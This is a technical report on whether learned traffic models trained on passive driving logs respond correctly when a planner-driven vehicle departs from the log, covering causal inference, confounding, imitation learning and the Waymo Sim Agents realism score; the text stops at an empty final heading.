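# Do traffic models learned from driving logs respond correctly when a vehicle departs from the log?

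## Background: learned traffic and the question a simulator asks of it

Traffic simulation is one of the main tools developers use to test and train self-driving vehicles. The ego vehicle is the vehicle under test, and the planner is the software that decides how it drives. The simulator must supply behaviour for everything else that moves, such as other cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and the outcome of a test depends heavily on where that behaviour comes from.

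Most learned traffic comes, directly or indirectly, from recordings. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the larger collections, nuPlan, which contains 1,282 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The researchers told the human operators to drive naturally and safely. The operators and the people behind them braked when they saw a reason to. Such a log is passive, because nobody made a vehicle brake or swerve to find out how others would react.

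The rest of this report uses one scene as its example. The ego vehicle approaches a junction at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and another car follows 19 metres behind at the same speed. In the log, the ego's driver brakes to a stop, and the car behind stops two metres behind it. A developer now replays the scene in a simulator with a new planner driving the ego vehicle, and the planner brakes just as firmly but two seconds earlier. How should the car behind respond to the earlier braking?

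### Replay, rules and learned models

The simplest policy for other road users is log replay, in which each repeats its recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does. *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Entities for Behavior-Realistic Driving Simulation* (Ransiek, Reis et al., 2024) defines replay as a function of the recorded trajectory alone, with no term for anything the road user observes. Replay matches the recording exactly while the ego vehicle also keeps to the log. But if the ego vehicle brakes two seconds early and stops 20 metres short of its recorded stopping place, the replayed vehicle behind drives into it, a collision that an attentive driver would have avoided.

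How often this happens depends on the scenes. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), a test built on the nuPlan logs, contains 2,636 scenes in which the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path. Replaying the other road users produced at least one collision with the ego vehicle in 83.46% of them. Zhang, Peng and colleagues chose scenes where the departure would cause conflict, so this figure doesn't estimate the collision rate in everyday simulation. It does show that replay is of little use when the ego vehicle's new path crosses another road user's recorded path.

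A second option is to give the follower a rule. The standard choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap d to the car in front and the closing speed Δv:

acceleration = A × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (g/d)²], where g = d₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(AB))

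Here v₀ is the driver's desired speed, A the maximum acceleration, B a comfortable braking rate, T the desired time gap and d₀ the distance kept at a standstill. The first part of the bracket brings the car's speed towards v₀. The last part reduces the acceleration, and does so sharply once the actual gap d falls below the desired gap g, which grows when the car is approaching the car ahead.

Plausible values for a town are v₀ = 15 m/s, A = 1 m/s², B = 2.25 m/s², T = 1.5 s and d₀ = 2 m. With both cars at 10 m/s and 19 metres apart, the follower's acceleration is almost zero, so it holds its distance. If the ego vehicle has instead slowed to 7 m/s and the gap has shrunk to 17 metres, the desired gap rises from 17 to 27 metres and the follower brakes at about 1.7 m/s², which avoids the false collision.

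Karnchanachari and colleagues use this rule in the nuPlan simulator as the reactive alternative to replay. Each simulated car starts at its logged position and speed, then follows the centre line of its lane while the rule sets its acceleration. Pedestrians and cyclists are still replayed because the researchers judged their behaviour too uncooperative to model this way. The rule has limitations for cars too. It includes no reaction time, so the follower starts to slow the instant the ego vehicle does. It also produces no accidents, which its inventors count as an advantage. Ransiek and colleagues find that rule-based road users in general are too accommodating and often stop to avoid a collision, whereas replayed ones make real drivers look more aggressive than they are.

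Learned traffic models are meant to improve on both. Such a model takes in the map and the recent motion of everyone in the scene, then produces the next movement of each road user it controls. These road users are called agents. The model's parameters come from the logs rather than from an engineer's idea of good driving, so in principle it can reproduce the hesitations, short gaps and local habits that a formula leaves out. In the *Apollo World* (2026) simulator, for example, a learned model generates the movements of all agents jointly, step by step, with a separate fallback module to catch invalid responses.

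### Learning by imitation

The usual way to fit a traffic model is imitation learning, and its simplest form is behaviour cloning. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a survey of the field, give the general recipe. Cut the logs into N pairs, each consisting of a situation sᵢ and the action aᵢ that a road user took in it. Then choose the parameters θ of the model π so as to minimise

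L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

where ℓ measures how far the model's output lies from the recorded action. For continuous actions such as an acceleration, ℓ is typically the squared error.

Many recent models choose instead from a fixed vocabulary of short movements, much as a language model chooses the next word. The loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded movement. If the follower in the log braked gently and the model gave gentle braking a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. If the model gave it a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.0. In *Flow-ERD*, Hwang, Om and colleagues (2026) write the same objective for a whole scene as a sum over time steps, and point out that each prediction is based on history from the log.

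Each term in that sum pairs a recorded situation with the move that followed it. No term covers how this follower would respond if the ego vehicle braked two seconds sooner, because the log contains no such response. When the planner brakes early, the model still produces a movement for the follower by extrapolating from the patterns that fit the recorded cases. The loss does not measure whether those patterns hold outside those cases.

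Engineers can use such a model in open loop or in closed loop. In open loop, the model predicts from recorded states, and its output does not feed back into the scene. In closed loop, each step starts from the simulated state, so the new positions of the follower and the ego become part of the next input. One closed-loop run is called a rollout, and it commonly starts from one second of recorded history and simulates the next eight seconds.

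Behaviour cloning trains a model in open loop, but simulation runs it in closed loop, where small errors carry the agents into situations unlike the training data and lead to larger errors. This problem, known as covariate shift, would arise even if the ego vehicle repeated its log exactly, so fixing it does not necessarily make the follower respond correctly to early braking. For example, *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus et al., 2024) proposes letting the model run on its own output during training but choosing, at each step and for each agent, whichever of the model's K most likely movements ends closest to the recording. The agents learn to recover from their own errors in scenes that remain close to the recorded ones.

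### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

The developer's question about the follower is causal. The standard vocabulary for causal questions comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts them into three levels called seeing, doing and imagining.

Seeing means observing what happened in the logs, for example by finding every approach on which the ego vehicle braked early and counting how often the car behind braked hard. This estimates the conditional probability of hard braking given early braking, and enough data will make the estimate precise. But the ego vehicle's operators had reasons for braking early. If a child stood at the kerb, for example, the driver behind may have seen the child too and braked for the same reason.

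Doing, or intervention, means setting the ego vehicle's motion from outside, regardless of what would normally have caused it, and observing what follows. Pearl writes this with the notation do(...). The probability that the follower brakes hard given do(ego brakes early) is how often followers would brake hard if we made the ego vehicle brake early, whether or not a child was there. A planner under test is an intervention in this sense, because its braking comes from its own program and not from the reasons the operator had when the log was recorded. Pearl says that passive observation alone cannot tell us the effect of an intervention, "regardless of how big the data". We also need an experiment or assumptions about what causes what.

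Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) state in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that, for a model conditioned on an ego action, the two levels agree when the recorded action carries no information about the world beyond what the model's input history already contains. This condition may hold if the child is visible in that history. But if the operator saw the child and the recording did not capture it, the early braking is itself evidence that the child is there. A model that has learned this association will still treat braking as a sign of a child when the planner brakes for another reason.

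Imagining means answering a counterfactual question about one particular episode whose outcome we already know. For example, the driver behind the ego braked when the ego's operator braked, and we want to know what that driver would have done if the ego had braked two seconds sooner. The answer should also use the part of the log after the point where the ego's action is changed. If the recording shows the driver behind reacting very late, that is evidence that the driver was distracted, and may well have been distracted two seconds earlier. Zhang and co-authors describe three steps: infer the episode's hidden state from the whole recording, replace the ego's action, and simulate forward with the same hidden state.

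The study covers only the first second or so after the ego vehicle's action changes, because drivers need about that long to perceive the change and react. During that time, the follower should keep doing roughly what it did in the log. Log replay is therefore close to right for the first second, although it works very badly over eight seconds. A simulated follower that brakes at the same instant as the ego vehicle is suspect.

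### Counterfactual validity

Rahmani and colleagues call the resulting problem "the causality gap" and consider it perhaps the most pervasive problem in the methods they survey. The training data are observational, but a simulator's main use is to find out "what would surrounding agents do if the ego vehicle behaved differently" from the log. They say that existing remedies, such as perturbing the training data or letting agents learn by driving against one another, address the gap only indirectly and without any principled guarantee.

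Counterfactual validity, the property at issue here, means that simulated agents respond to an intervention on the ego vehicle as the real road users would have responded. The term is used more broadly here than in Pearl's causal hierarchy, where counterfactuals are the third level. Most traffic models receive a second of history and never see how the episode continued, so they can at best predict what drivers in such a situation would do, which belongs to Pearl's second level, intervention. For these models, validity means producing the right distribution of responses. If one driver in fifty would react dangerously late to the early braking, about one rollout in fifty should show such a reaction.

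The field's benchmarks score realism by how closely rollouts match the statistics of the recorded scene. Traffic can be realistic in this sense without reacting to a vehicle that departs from the log. *SimNet* (2021), which introduced an early learned simulator, rates log replay as perfectly realistic but not reactive at all.

A simulated vehicle can react to a change and still respond incorrectly. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) compares several simulators over 288 closed-loop scenarios and finds that their vehicles begin to react at about the right time but with the wrong force. In one simulator, World Engine, the median peak acceleration or braking was 4.7 m/s², compared with 2.3 m/s² for the same vehicles in the logs. World Engine would pass a test that checked only whether the following vehicle reacted. Because the reference is logged behaviour, this comparison can detect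 reactions that are unlike human driving in general, but it cannot establish what these drivers would have done in the altered scene.

Safety is the easiest of the three to mistake for validity, because collisions are easy to count. The learned models in *ReactSim-Bench* reduced the average number of agents at fault in a collision with the ego vehicle from 0.98 per scene under replay to between 0.14 and 0.62. But the benchmark scores collisions, near misses, road departures, wrong-way driving and physically impossible motion, and a follower that always braked needlessly early could do well on all of them. Human drivers sometimes look away or misjudge a gap, and Rahmani and colleagues note that rare late responses determine crash risk. Simulated traffic that never responds late is therefore unrealistically safe.

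For the car behind the ego vehicle, this leaves three questions to test:

1. Does its behaviour change when the ego brakes early? Under log replay it does not, and a learned model that has merely memorised how such approaches usually go may not do much better.

2. Does it change on information the driver could have had? A driver can see brake lights, a shrinking gap or a red signal, and may slow in anticipation of a stop. No driver can see the planner's next decision. *CaFe* (2026), which deals with simulators that instruct one vehicle to carry out a manoeuvre, warns that revealing the manoeuvre in advance can reproduce the recorded response while letting the surrounding agents anticipate it too soon.

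3. Does it change as a person's would, in its timing, its force and its variation from one driver to the next? The log of this scene cannot settle that by itself, because it contains one approach to the junction, on which the ego braked once, at the later moment.

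## What passive logs can and cannot tell about responses

A large collection of logs contains thousands of approaches to junctions in which the car in front braked early, late, hard or not at all. Together, these examples can sometimes show how the car behind would respond if a planner made the car in front brake, and basic probability theory gives the conditions under which they do.

### From the log to the intervention

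Call the car behind agent B. Divide time into steps of a tenth of a second, and write eₜ for the ego vehicle's movement in step t and bₜ for B's. The history hₜ holds everything on record before step t, including the map, the signals and the earlier movements of both vehicles. (Other road users would add further factors of the same kind.) The target is the probability of each sequence of movements B might make, given the starting history and an ego trajectory e* that someone sets from outside:

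p(b₁, …, b_T | h₁, do(e*₁, …, e*_T))

Logs provide something else, namely how often the movements of the two vehicles occur together. The chain rule of probability splits this joint probability into two factors for each step:

p(e₁, b₁, …, e_T, b_T | h₁) = ∏ₜ p(eₜ | hₜ) × p(bₜ | hₜ, eₜ)

No driver reacts to another car within a tenth of a second. So if nothing unrecorded affects both vehicles at once, the second factor doesn't depend on eₜ and simplifies to p(bₜ | hₜ). The first factor then describes how the ego's operator chose to drive, and the second describes how B responded to earlier events.

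Under an intervention, the ego's factor becomes 1 for the imposed movement e*ₜ and 0 for every other. B's factors stay as they were:

p(b₁, …, b_T | h₁, do(e*₁, …, e*_T)) = ∏ₜ p(bₜ | h*ₜ)

Here h*ₜ is the history with the recorded ego movements replaced by the imposed ones. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove the general rule, which they call the truncated factorisation product. It removes the factors for the variables you set and keeps the rest.

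Selecting the logs in which the ego happened to follow e* gives a different answer because it retains the ego's factor. Suppose operators usually merge only after B, the car behind, has made room. B then yields in nearly all recorded merges, but it may not yield to a planner that merges without waiting. A model that receives the ego's whole future trajectory as an input can learn this misleading relationship, and its agents may then respond too soon, like the car in *CaFe* that slows before a cut-in is observable.

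### When imitation is enough

The formula is only useful if the logs supply B's factors, and that takes three conditions.

The recorded history must contain every common cause of the ego's behaviour and B's. If something unrecorded influenced both, p(bₜ | hₜ) mixes B's response to the ego with B's response to that hidden influence. A hidden influence on B alone does not cause this problem. For example, logs don't record whether the driver behind is sleepy. But if the ego's operator knew only what B's motion showed about this, the operator's braking gives no extra information about whether the driver is sleepy. The mix of sleepy and alert drivers behind the ego is then the same whether an operator or a planner brakes. The common causes must also be in the model's input, which may contain less than the log. For a model that receives one second of history, a pedestrian who went out of sight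 three seconds ago is a hidden common cause.

The logs must also cover the situations that the intervention leads to, a requirement known as support. Formally, p(e*ₜ | hₜ) must exceed zero at every history the simulation can reach, and in practice it must be large enough to yield a usable number of examples. Long deviations are harder to cover. If operators would have made the imposed choice half the time at each of ten successive decisions, only about one log in a thousand contains the whole sequence. A model can compensate by treating different histories as alike, for example whenever the gap and both speeds match, but this assumes that nothing else in the history matters. Dangerous situations are the hardest to cover. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, note that the share of the data containing such situations shrinks rapidly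 as scenes become more complex.

Finally, B's behaviour rule must stay the same when the planner takes over. The theory assumes that each variable gets its value from its own mechanism and that setting one variable leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Real drivers may violate this assumption. Rahmani and colleagues describe research on trust that explains why the same driver may follow an automated vehicle closely after watching it drive smoothly, but stay far back after watching it stop abruptly. If people recognise the ego as automated and treat it differently, logs of human-driven cars contain the wrong rule.

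Where all three conditions hold, plain imitation learns the right response. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the behaviour-cloning loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal p(bₜ | hₜ) at every history in the logs, and these probabilities are the factors in the formula. The simulator then carries out the intervention by taking the ego's movement from the planner and drawing B's from the model, one step at a time, so the developer does not have to add any causal machinery.

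Steady car-following on an open road probably comes close to this case. The driver behind responds mainly to the gap and the speed of the car in front, the logs record both, and drivers vary their speed for many reasons. Busy junctions with parked cars and pedestrians are less likely to fit. Bareinboim and colleagues warn that most real-world settings violate the assumption that the data include every relevant factor.

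### Two cues that almost always agree

Even with no hidden variables, a model can learn the wrong response if the log contains few examples of some situations. Suppose a log contains 1,000 approaches to a traffic light, each with a lead car and B behind it. In the simulation, the ego will take the lead car's place. The light is red on 500 approaches, and the lead car brakes on all of them. On the 500 green approaches, the lead car drives on in 480 and brakes in 20, perhaps because the driver has spotted a parking space. The lead car therefore brakes at red or drives on at green in 980 of the 1,000 approaches. In the log, B brakes whenever the lead car does.

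Now compare two simple models of B. One brakes when the light is red, and the other brakes when the lead car brakes.

| Light | Lead car | Approaches in the log | B in the log | Model that follows the light | Model that follows the lead car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Brakes | 500 | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| Green | Drives on | 480 | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
| Green | Brakes | 20 | Brakes | Drives on | Brakes |
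| Red | Drives on | 0 | No data | Brakes | Drives on |

On the log, the first model is right 98% of the time and the second 100%, so a developer might well accept either. Under do(brake at green), the first model is wrong every time and B drives into the ego, while with the second, B brakes every time, as the real followers did.

Only 20 approaches in the log contain the evidence needed to reject the first model. A model that predicts from the light alone minimizes its loss by giving braking at green a probability of 0.04, which leaves an average loss of 0.084 per approach. Taking the lead car into account can therefore reduce the average loss by at most 0.084. A large network has thousands of other details to fit and may learn to rely on the light first. Researchers call reliance on a cue that accompanies the actual cause "causal confusion" and have studied it in trained networks.

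Twenty examples also give little information about how drivers vary. If one follower in fifty reacts dangerously late, a sample of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of including none of them. A model that fitted such a sample perfectly would simulate no dangerously late reactions.

The last row of the table has no data. If the planner drives through a red light, the model that follows the lead car sends B through after it, despite its perfect score on the log. Anyone who knows the traffic rules would expect most drivers to stop, but that knowledge comes from outside the log. Without the 20 exceptions, both models would fit every recorded approach, and the data would give no reason to prefer one over the other at green either.

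### A hazard missing from the log

Suppose instead that the log lacks something both drivers noticed. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of car horns, which drivers hear but a purely visual dataset leaves out. A child half hidden behind a parked car could have the same effect. Write U for the presence of such a hazard, and assume the following:

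- The hazard is present on 10% of approaches, so P(U) = 0.1.
- The ego's operator brakes with probability 0.9 when it is present and 0.05 when it is not.
- B brakes with probability 0.95 when the hazard is present, whatever the ego does. Without the hazard, B brakes with probability 0.6 if the ego brakes and 0.02 if it does not.

In the log, the ego brakes on 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135 of approaches. The hazard is present on 0.09 of all approaches with braking, which is two thirds of that 0.135. So

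P(B brakes | ego brakes) = ⅔ × 0.95 + ⅓ × 0.6 = 0.83

When a planner brakes for reasons of its own, the hazard is no more common than usual:

P(B brakes | do(ego brakes)) = 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.635

A perfect imitator learns the first number, 0.83, and more data only bring its estimate closer to that value. If braking were imposed 1,000 times, about 167 simulated followers would fail to brake, compared with 365 real ones. The simulator leaves out more than half of the cases in which the planner's braking is most likely to cause a rear-end collision.

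The error reverses when the planner does not brake. When an operator in the log drives on, the road is usually clear, so B brakes on only 3% of those approaches. Under do(ego does not brake), B would brake on 11.3% of approaches (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.113), nearly four times as many, because some followers would see the hazard even though the planner drove on.

If the log had recorded the hazard U, the developer could easily correct the estimate by calculating B's response separately with and without the hazard, then weighting the two by how common the hazard is overall instead of how common it is when the ego brakes. Causal researchers call this back-door adjustment. Without U, the data hardly constrain the probability that B brakes under the intervention. The ego and B both braked on 11% of approaches. On the 86.5% where the ego did not brake, we don't know what B would have done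 if the ego had braked. The probability is 0.11 if none of those followers would have braked and 0.98 if all of them would have.

A hidden common cause can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In an invented medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients. But 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% if nobody did. Physicians prescribe the drug mostly to patients with a symptom that accompanies natural resistance to the disease, so the harmful drug looks helpful in data that don't record the symptom.

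A hidden cause can affect two cars even if neither driver noticed it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) uses one framework for hidden causes that the expert, here the driver, observes and those the expert does not. A gust of wind that pushes two cars sideways would be the second kind.

Some hidden variables do no harm if the model uses the right inputs. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) tests this on a modified highway scenario built from drone recordings, in which unrecorded weather affects both a neighbouring car's braking and the measure of driving success. An imitator whose only input was the speed of the car in front reproduced the distribution of success almost exactly. The task was to match one driver's results, which is easier than predicting how other people respond to a new manoeuvre. Still,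 the experiment gives a reason not to assume that every extra input helps.

### Mistaking an imposed action for evidence

In a rollout, the hazard problem recurs at every step. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses it for sequence models, which generate each item from all the items before it. Its simplest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told which box holds the prize always opens that box, so a model trained on the expert's choices learns that an opened box contains a prize. When the model has to choose, it lacks the expert's information and picks at random, but it then predicts with certainty that the box it picked contains the prize, although the correct probability is one half.

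The mistake comes from a single term. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the outcome. Updating on the action as if the expert had chosen it gives

p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) × p(a | θ) × p(o | θ, a)

whereas treating it as an intervention gives

p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) × p(o | θ, a)

The extra term p(a | θ) is the evidence contained in an informed person's choice. An uninformed choice contains no such evidence.

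Feedback that contradicts the error may not correct it. Ortega and colleagues also simulate five slot-machine levers, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Under the first formula, pulling a lever multiplies by six the odds that it is the best, relative to any one other lever. A failure to pay out divides those odds by three, so each losing pull still doubles them overall. In the three sample runs they show, the imitator that used this formula settled on a wrong lever twice, while the one that treated its own pulls as interventions settled on the best lever all three times.

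Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test for 2,000 steps in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. Under some settings the imitator picked a lever at random and repeated it indefinitely, which gave a success rate of one in five. Slightly different settings could take it from matching the expert to failing completely. They call the repetition latching, and note that earlier researchers had seen it in the steering, braking and acceleration of learned driving systems.

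In a traffic simulator, the planner makes the uninformed choice. The traffic model treats a history in which the ego brakes the same way as one in which a person braked for a reason. In the example above, one braking decision raises the implied probability of a hazard from 10% to 67%. A second decision of equal weight would raise it to 97%, although the planner may have braked both times for reasons unrelated to B.

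To match the target distribution, the model should drop the evidence from the planner's choices but keep the evidence from B's own earlier movements. If the simulated B has already reacted late, the model should count this as evidence that B is distracted, since a real distracted driver would probably stay distracted for a while. An exception arises when another part of the simulator sets the hidden fact. If the simulator controls a traffic light that the model cannot observe, the model may randomly draw a braking movement for B and then continue as though the light were red when it is green.

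Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which an expert shows what the right action would have been at each point the model reaches. A fixed set of logs has no expert to ask, and Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem. They stress that it "is not a problem of data sparsity", because it would persist even if the dataset contained every possible sequence. But they expect the problem to be negligible in domains where the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

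The effect of a hidden fact therefore depends on how quickly it shows up in the record. A child who walks into view soon becomes part of the recorded scene, but a single blast of a horn never does. Swamy and colleagues prove that when the hidden fact stays fixed for a whole episode and the observations gradually reveal it, a learner that practises in the environment can eventually match the expert's average performance. Behaviour cloning may still fail in this setting. When the hidden fact changes from step to step and leaves only a brief trace, a longer history does not help the learner estimate it better.

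### The causal hierarchy theorem

These examples are instances of a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues. They work with structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of other variables and outside influences. They prove that, for almost every such model, observations are not enough to answer all questions about interventions, and interventions are not enough to answer all questions about counterfactuals. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. They also show that the first part of the result, about observations and interventions, holds for every such model.

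The proof of that step takes any true model whose variables depend on one another and constructs an alternative in which a single hidden variable sets all the values at once, with the same frequencies. The two models produce identical data, but in the alternative, changing one variable by hand leaves all the others unchanged.

Log replay matches the logs' statistics exactly, even though vehicle B does not respond to anything the ego vehicle does. So no comparison with the logs' own statistics, however detailed, can rank a model that responds correctly above log replay.

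The theorem still allows causal conclusions from passive data, but only with further assumptions, such as the three conditions above. Bareinboim and colleagues say in a footnote that the theorem is "not to be understood as a general impossibility result", and much of their chapter explains which assumptions make such conclusions possible.

More recent work measures how much observational data leaves out about interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems with n variables in which this missing information grows in proportion to n², even with unlimited observational data. This is a worst case, and much less may be missing in ordinary traffic. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies models that agree on the whole observed history but differ under intervention, and calculates how far beyond the observations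 one has to go to tell them apart.

Simply giving a model the ego vehicle's action as an input does not help either, because, as Ma and colleagues point out, logs record outcomes only for the actions someone took.

### Learning from other people's experiments

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) partly answers Pearl's warning about passive observation. Data that a learner receives passively can still contain experiments. Someone who reads a report of a clinical trial, for instance, learns from interventions that other people carried out.

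One network learned by behaviour cloning from the records of an expert working with systems of five linked variables, A to E. In each record the expert first set every variable in turn to see what else changed, then used the findings to maximise one chosen variable. D never influenced E in the training systems, but in the test systems it did, and it was on the main route to changing E. The network experimented as the expert had, found the new link and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal strategy much more closely than they matched rules based on correlation.

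The reply applies only weakly to traffic models, because the network had two advantages that they lack. Its training records were full of deliberate interventions, whereas the human operators who drove for nuPlan's logs had instructions to drive naturally. The network could also experiment on each new system before it had to perform, and follow-up tests showed that observation alone was not enough. A simulated follower cannot test how human drivers respond, because everything it encounters comes from the planner, the recording or the traffic model itself. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their causal systems are small and that hidden common causes remain a problem for passive learners.

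Another of their findings could be more useful. In training, several features of an object always occurred together with a reward. Networks that also learned to predict a written explanation of which feature mattered later chose by that feature when the features no longer occurred together. Operators could add something similar to a driving log by noting why they braked. The note "braked for a child at the kerb" would record a common cause that is otherwise hidden.

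Logs also differ in how closely they happen to resemble an experiment. If software drove the ego during the recording, the developer can store the inputs that determined its braking and give them to B's model. This removes the usual way a hidden hazard affects both vehicles. An automated car braking for a shadow comes close to a proper experiment, because the driver behind has no reason to brake for it. Rahmani and colleagues suggest deliberately using automated vehicles to probe human responses.

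### One driver or many

The target so far has been the distribution of responses across the drivers who might be behind the ego. A developer reconstructing a near miss may instead want to know how one particular driver would have responded if the ego had acted differently. Even perfect experiments may not be enough to determine that.

Bareinboim and colleagues demonstrate this with a medical trial, and the same construction works for drivers. Suppose experiments show that half of all followers brake hard when the ego brakes early, and half brake hard when it brakes late. In one population, half the drivers are tense and brake hard in both cases, while the other half are relaxed and brake hard in neither. In another, half the drivers brake hard only when the ego brakes early, and the other half only when it brakes late. Both populations would produce the same 50% rates in every experiment.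 But a driver who braked gently after the ego braked late would certainly have responded differently in the two populations if the ego had braked early, braking gently in the first and hard in the second.

More experiments cannot separate the two, because no driver goes through the same approach twice, once with the vehicle ahead braking early and once with it braking late. Other percentages can narrow the range. Suppose 30% of followers brake hard when the vehicle ahead brakes early, and 10% do when it brakes late. Then the probability that a follower who braked gently after late braking would have braked hard after early braking is between 22% and 33%. Experiments on other drivers cannot show where in that range the probability lies for this driver.

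Getting a single number requires an assumption about what produces each driver's response. The note *3 layer causal hierarchy* states that such probabilities require a structural equation model, or at least some of its properties. For a following driver, the equation might be the Intelligent Driver Model with a reaction delay. The developer would fit the delay and the preferred gap to the driver's recorded motion, then run the equation again behind an ego vehicle that brakes sooner. The result depends on the assumption that a driver who reacted slowly at the recorded moment would have reacted just as slowly two seconds earlier, and the developer cannot confirm this from the log of that approach.

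## What a realism score measures, and what happens when the model loses control of the ego vehicle

Developers often compare traffic models on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark run by the driverless-taxi company. It began in 2023, and its leaderboard remains open, although Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal competition for 2026. The benchmark's realism score compares simulated traffic with the log. By the causal hierarchy theorem, that comparison alone cannot establish that the car behind the ego vehicle responds correctly when the ego vehicle brakes early. How much evidence the score gives depends on what goes into it and on what controls the ego vehicle during the test.

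### From 32 rollouts to one number

The test set in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) has 44,920 scenes. For each scene, the entrant receives the map, the traffic signals and 1.1 seconds of recorded motion at ten steps per second. The entrant's model then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times for up to 128 road users, including the ego vehicle, and the entrant uploads the resulting trajectories. Waymo keeps the recording of those eight seconds secret.

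Waymo's server reduces every trajectory to a few features. Some describe the agent's motion (its speed, its acceleration, how fast it turns and how quickly that rate changes). Others describe its relation to other road users (distance to the nearest object, time to collision, whether it collided) and to the road (distance to the edge, whether it left the road). The 2025 version also includes whether the agent ran a red light, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page.

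The server then asks how probable the recorded features were according to the simulation. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, give a compact formula. For one agent and one feature, such as speed, pool the values from all 32 rollouts and all 80 time steps, sort them into 20 bins, and let P(k) be the share that falls in bin k. If the recorded agent was in bin kₜ at step t, the feature's likelihood is

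m = exp[(1/T) × Σ log P(kₜ)]

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the recorded values. Suppose the recorded follower drives at about 10 m/s for half of the eight seconds and stands still for the other half, ignoring the braking in between. If the simulated follower spends 60% of its time driving and 40% standing, the likelihood is √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49. If it stands for only 10% of the time, the likelihood is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.30.

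Collisions and road departures are instead recorded as one yes or no per rollout. If the recorded agent did not collide, its collision likelihood is roughly the share of rollouts in which the simulated agent did not collide. The realism score is a weighted average of all the feature likelihoods, averaged over scenes. In the original version, collisions and road departures each had twice the weight of any other feature.

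Because the formula pools over time, even an exact copy of the recording scores less than 1. In the example, a copy puts half the values in each bin and gets a likelihood of 0.5. No other histogram does better for that recording, since the average log probability is highest when the simulated shares match the recorded ones. Log replay therefore sets the practical upper bound on the score, which Montali and colleagues put at 0.722 for the 2023 version.

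Pooling also discards timing. If the recorded follower slows for two seconds near the end of the scene, a simulated follower that slows in the same way near the start gets the same likelihood for speed and acceleration. Montali and colleagues chose this because otherwise a model would have to reproduce each manoeuvre at the exact moment it occurs in the log. That is reasonable for judging driving style, but it makes the score a poor test of reactions. The distance and collision features catch some bad timing, since a follower that brakes too late gets too close.

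### The factorisation rule

The challenge requires entrants to split their model into a policy for the ego vehicle and a model of everyone else. At each step t, with history hₜ, the joint probability must have the form

q(egoₜ, othersₜ | hₜ) = π(egoₜ | hₜ) × q(othersₜ | hₜ)

This is the same factorisation as the one derived above for the ego vehicle and agent B. Both parts may use everything that happened before step t, but neither may use the other's movement in step t. Entrants must also simulate in closed loop, so that every agent observes the updated scene ten times a second. Together, these requirements exclude a model that samples every agent's eight-second future at once. In such a model, the follower could slow down because the sampled future already contains the ego's braking. Waymo says it set these requirements so that a developer could, in principle, replace the ego policy with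 a new version of the driving software and keep the traffic model.

The rule makes that replacement possible, but it never happens in the test. The entrant supplies both parts and may train them on the same logs or use two copies of one network. If so, the follower in every scored rollout drives behind an ego vehicle with the same habits as its own. If both parts have learned that cars usually go through on yellow, the ego vehicle goes through and the follower goes after it, so the score for that rollout doesn't depend on how the follower would respond if the ego vehicle stopped.

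Waymo also has trouble enforcing the rule, because the server receives only trajectories. In 2023, Montali and colleagues checked compliance by reading the teams' reports. MTR+++, which had the third-highest score among the learned models they list, replanned only every two seconds and did not separate the ego from the other agents. Another entry, CAD, generated complete futures and discarded those with collisions. Montali and colleagues point out that this can remove collisions the ego vehicle caused, which makes the planner look safer than it is. They suggest testing entries with an ego policy that the entrant does not control.

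Agents can score better by reacting less often. Waymo built a baseline from Wayformer, a motion prediction model. It scored 0.575 when its agents updated their plans twice a second and 0.338 when they updated ten times a second. Wayformer had been trained in open loop, so frequent updates probably gave its errors more chances to build up. A model like this scores higher when its agents go half a second at a time without responding to the ego vehicle.

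### Scores in 2026

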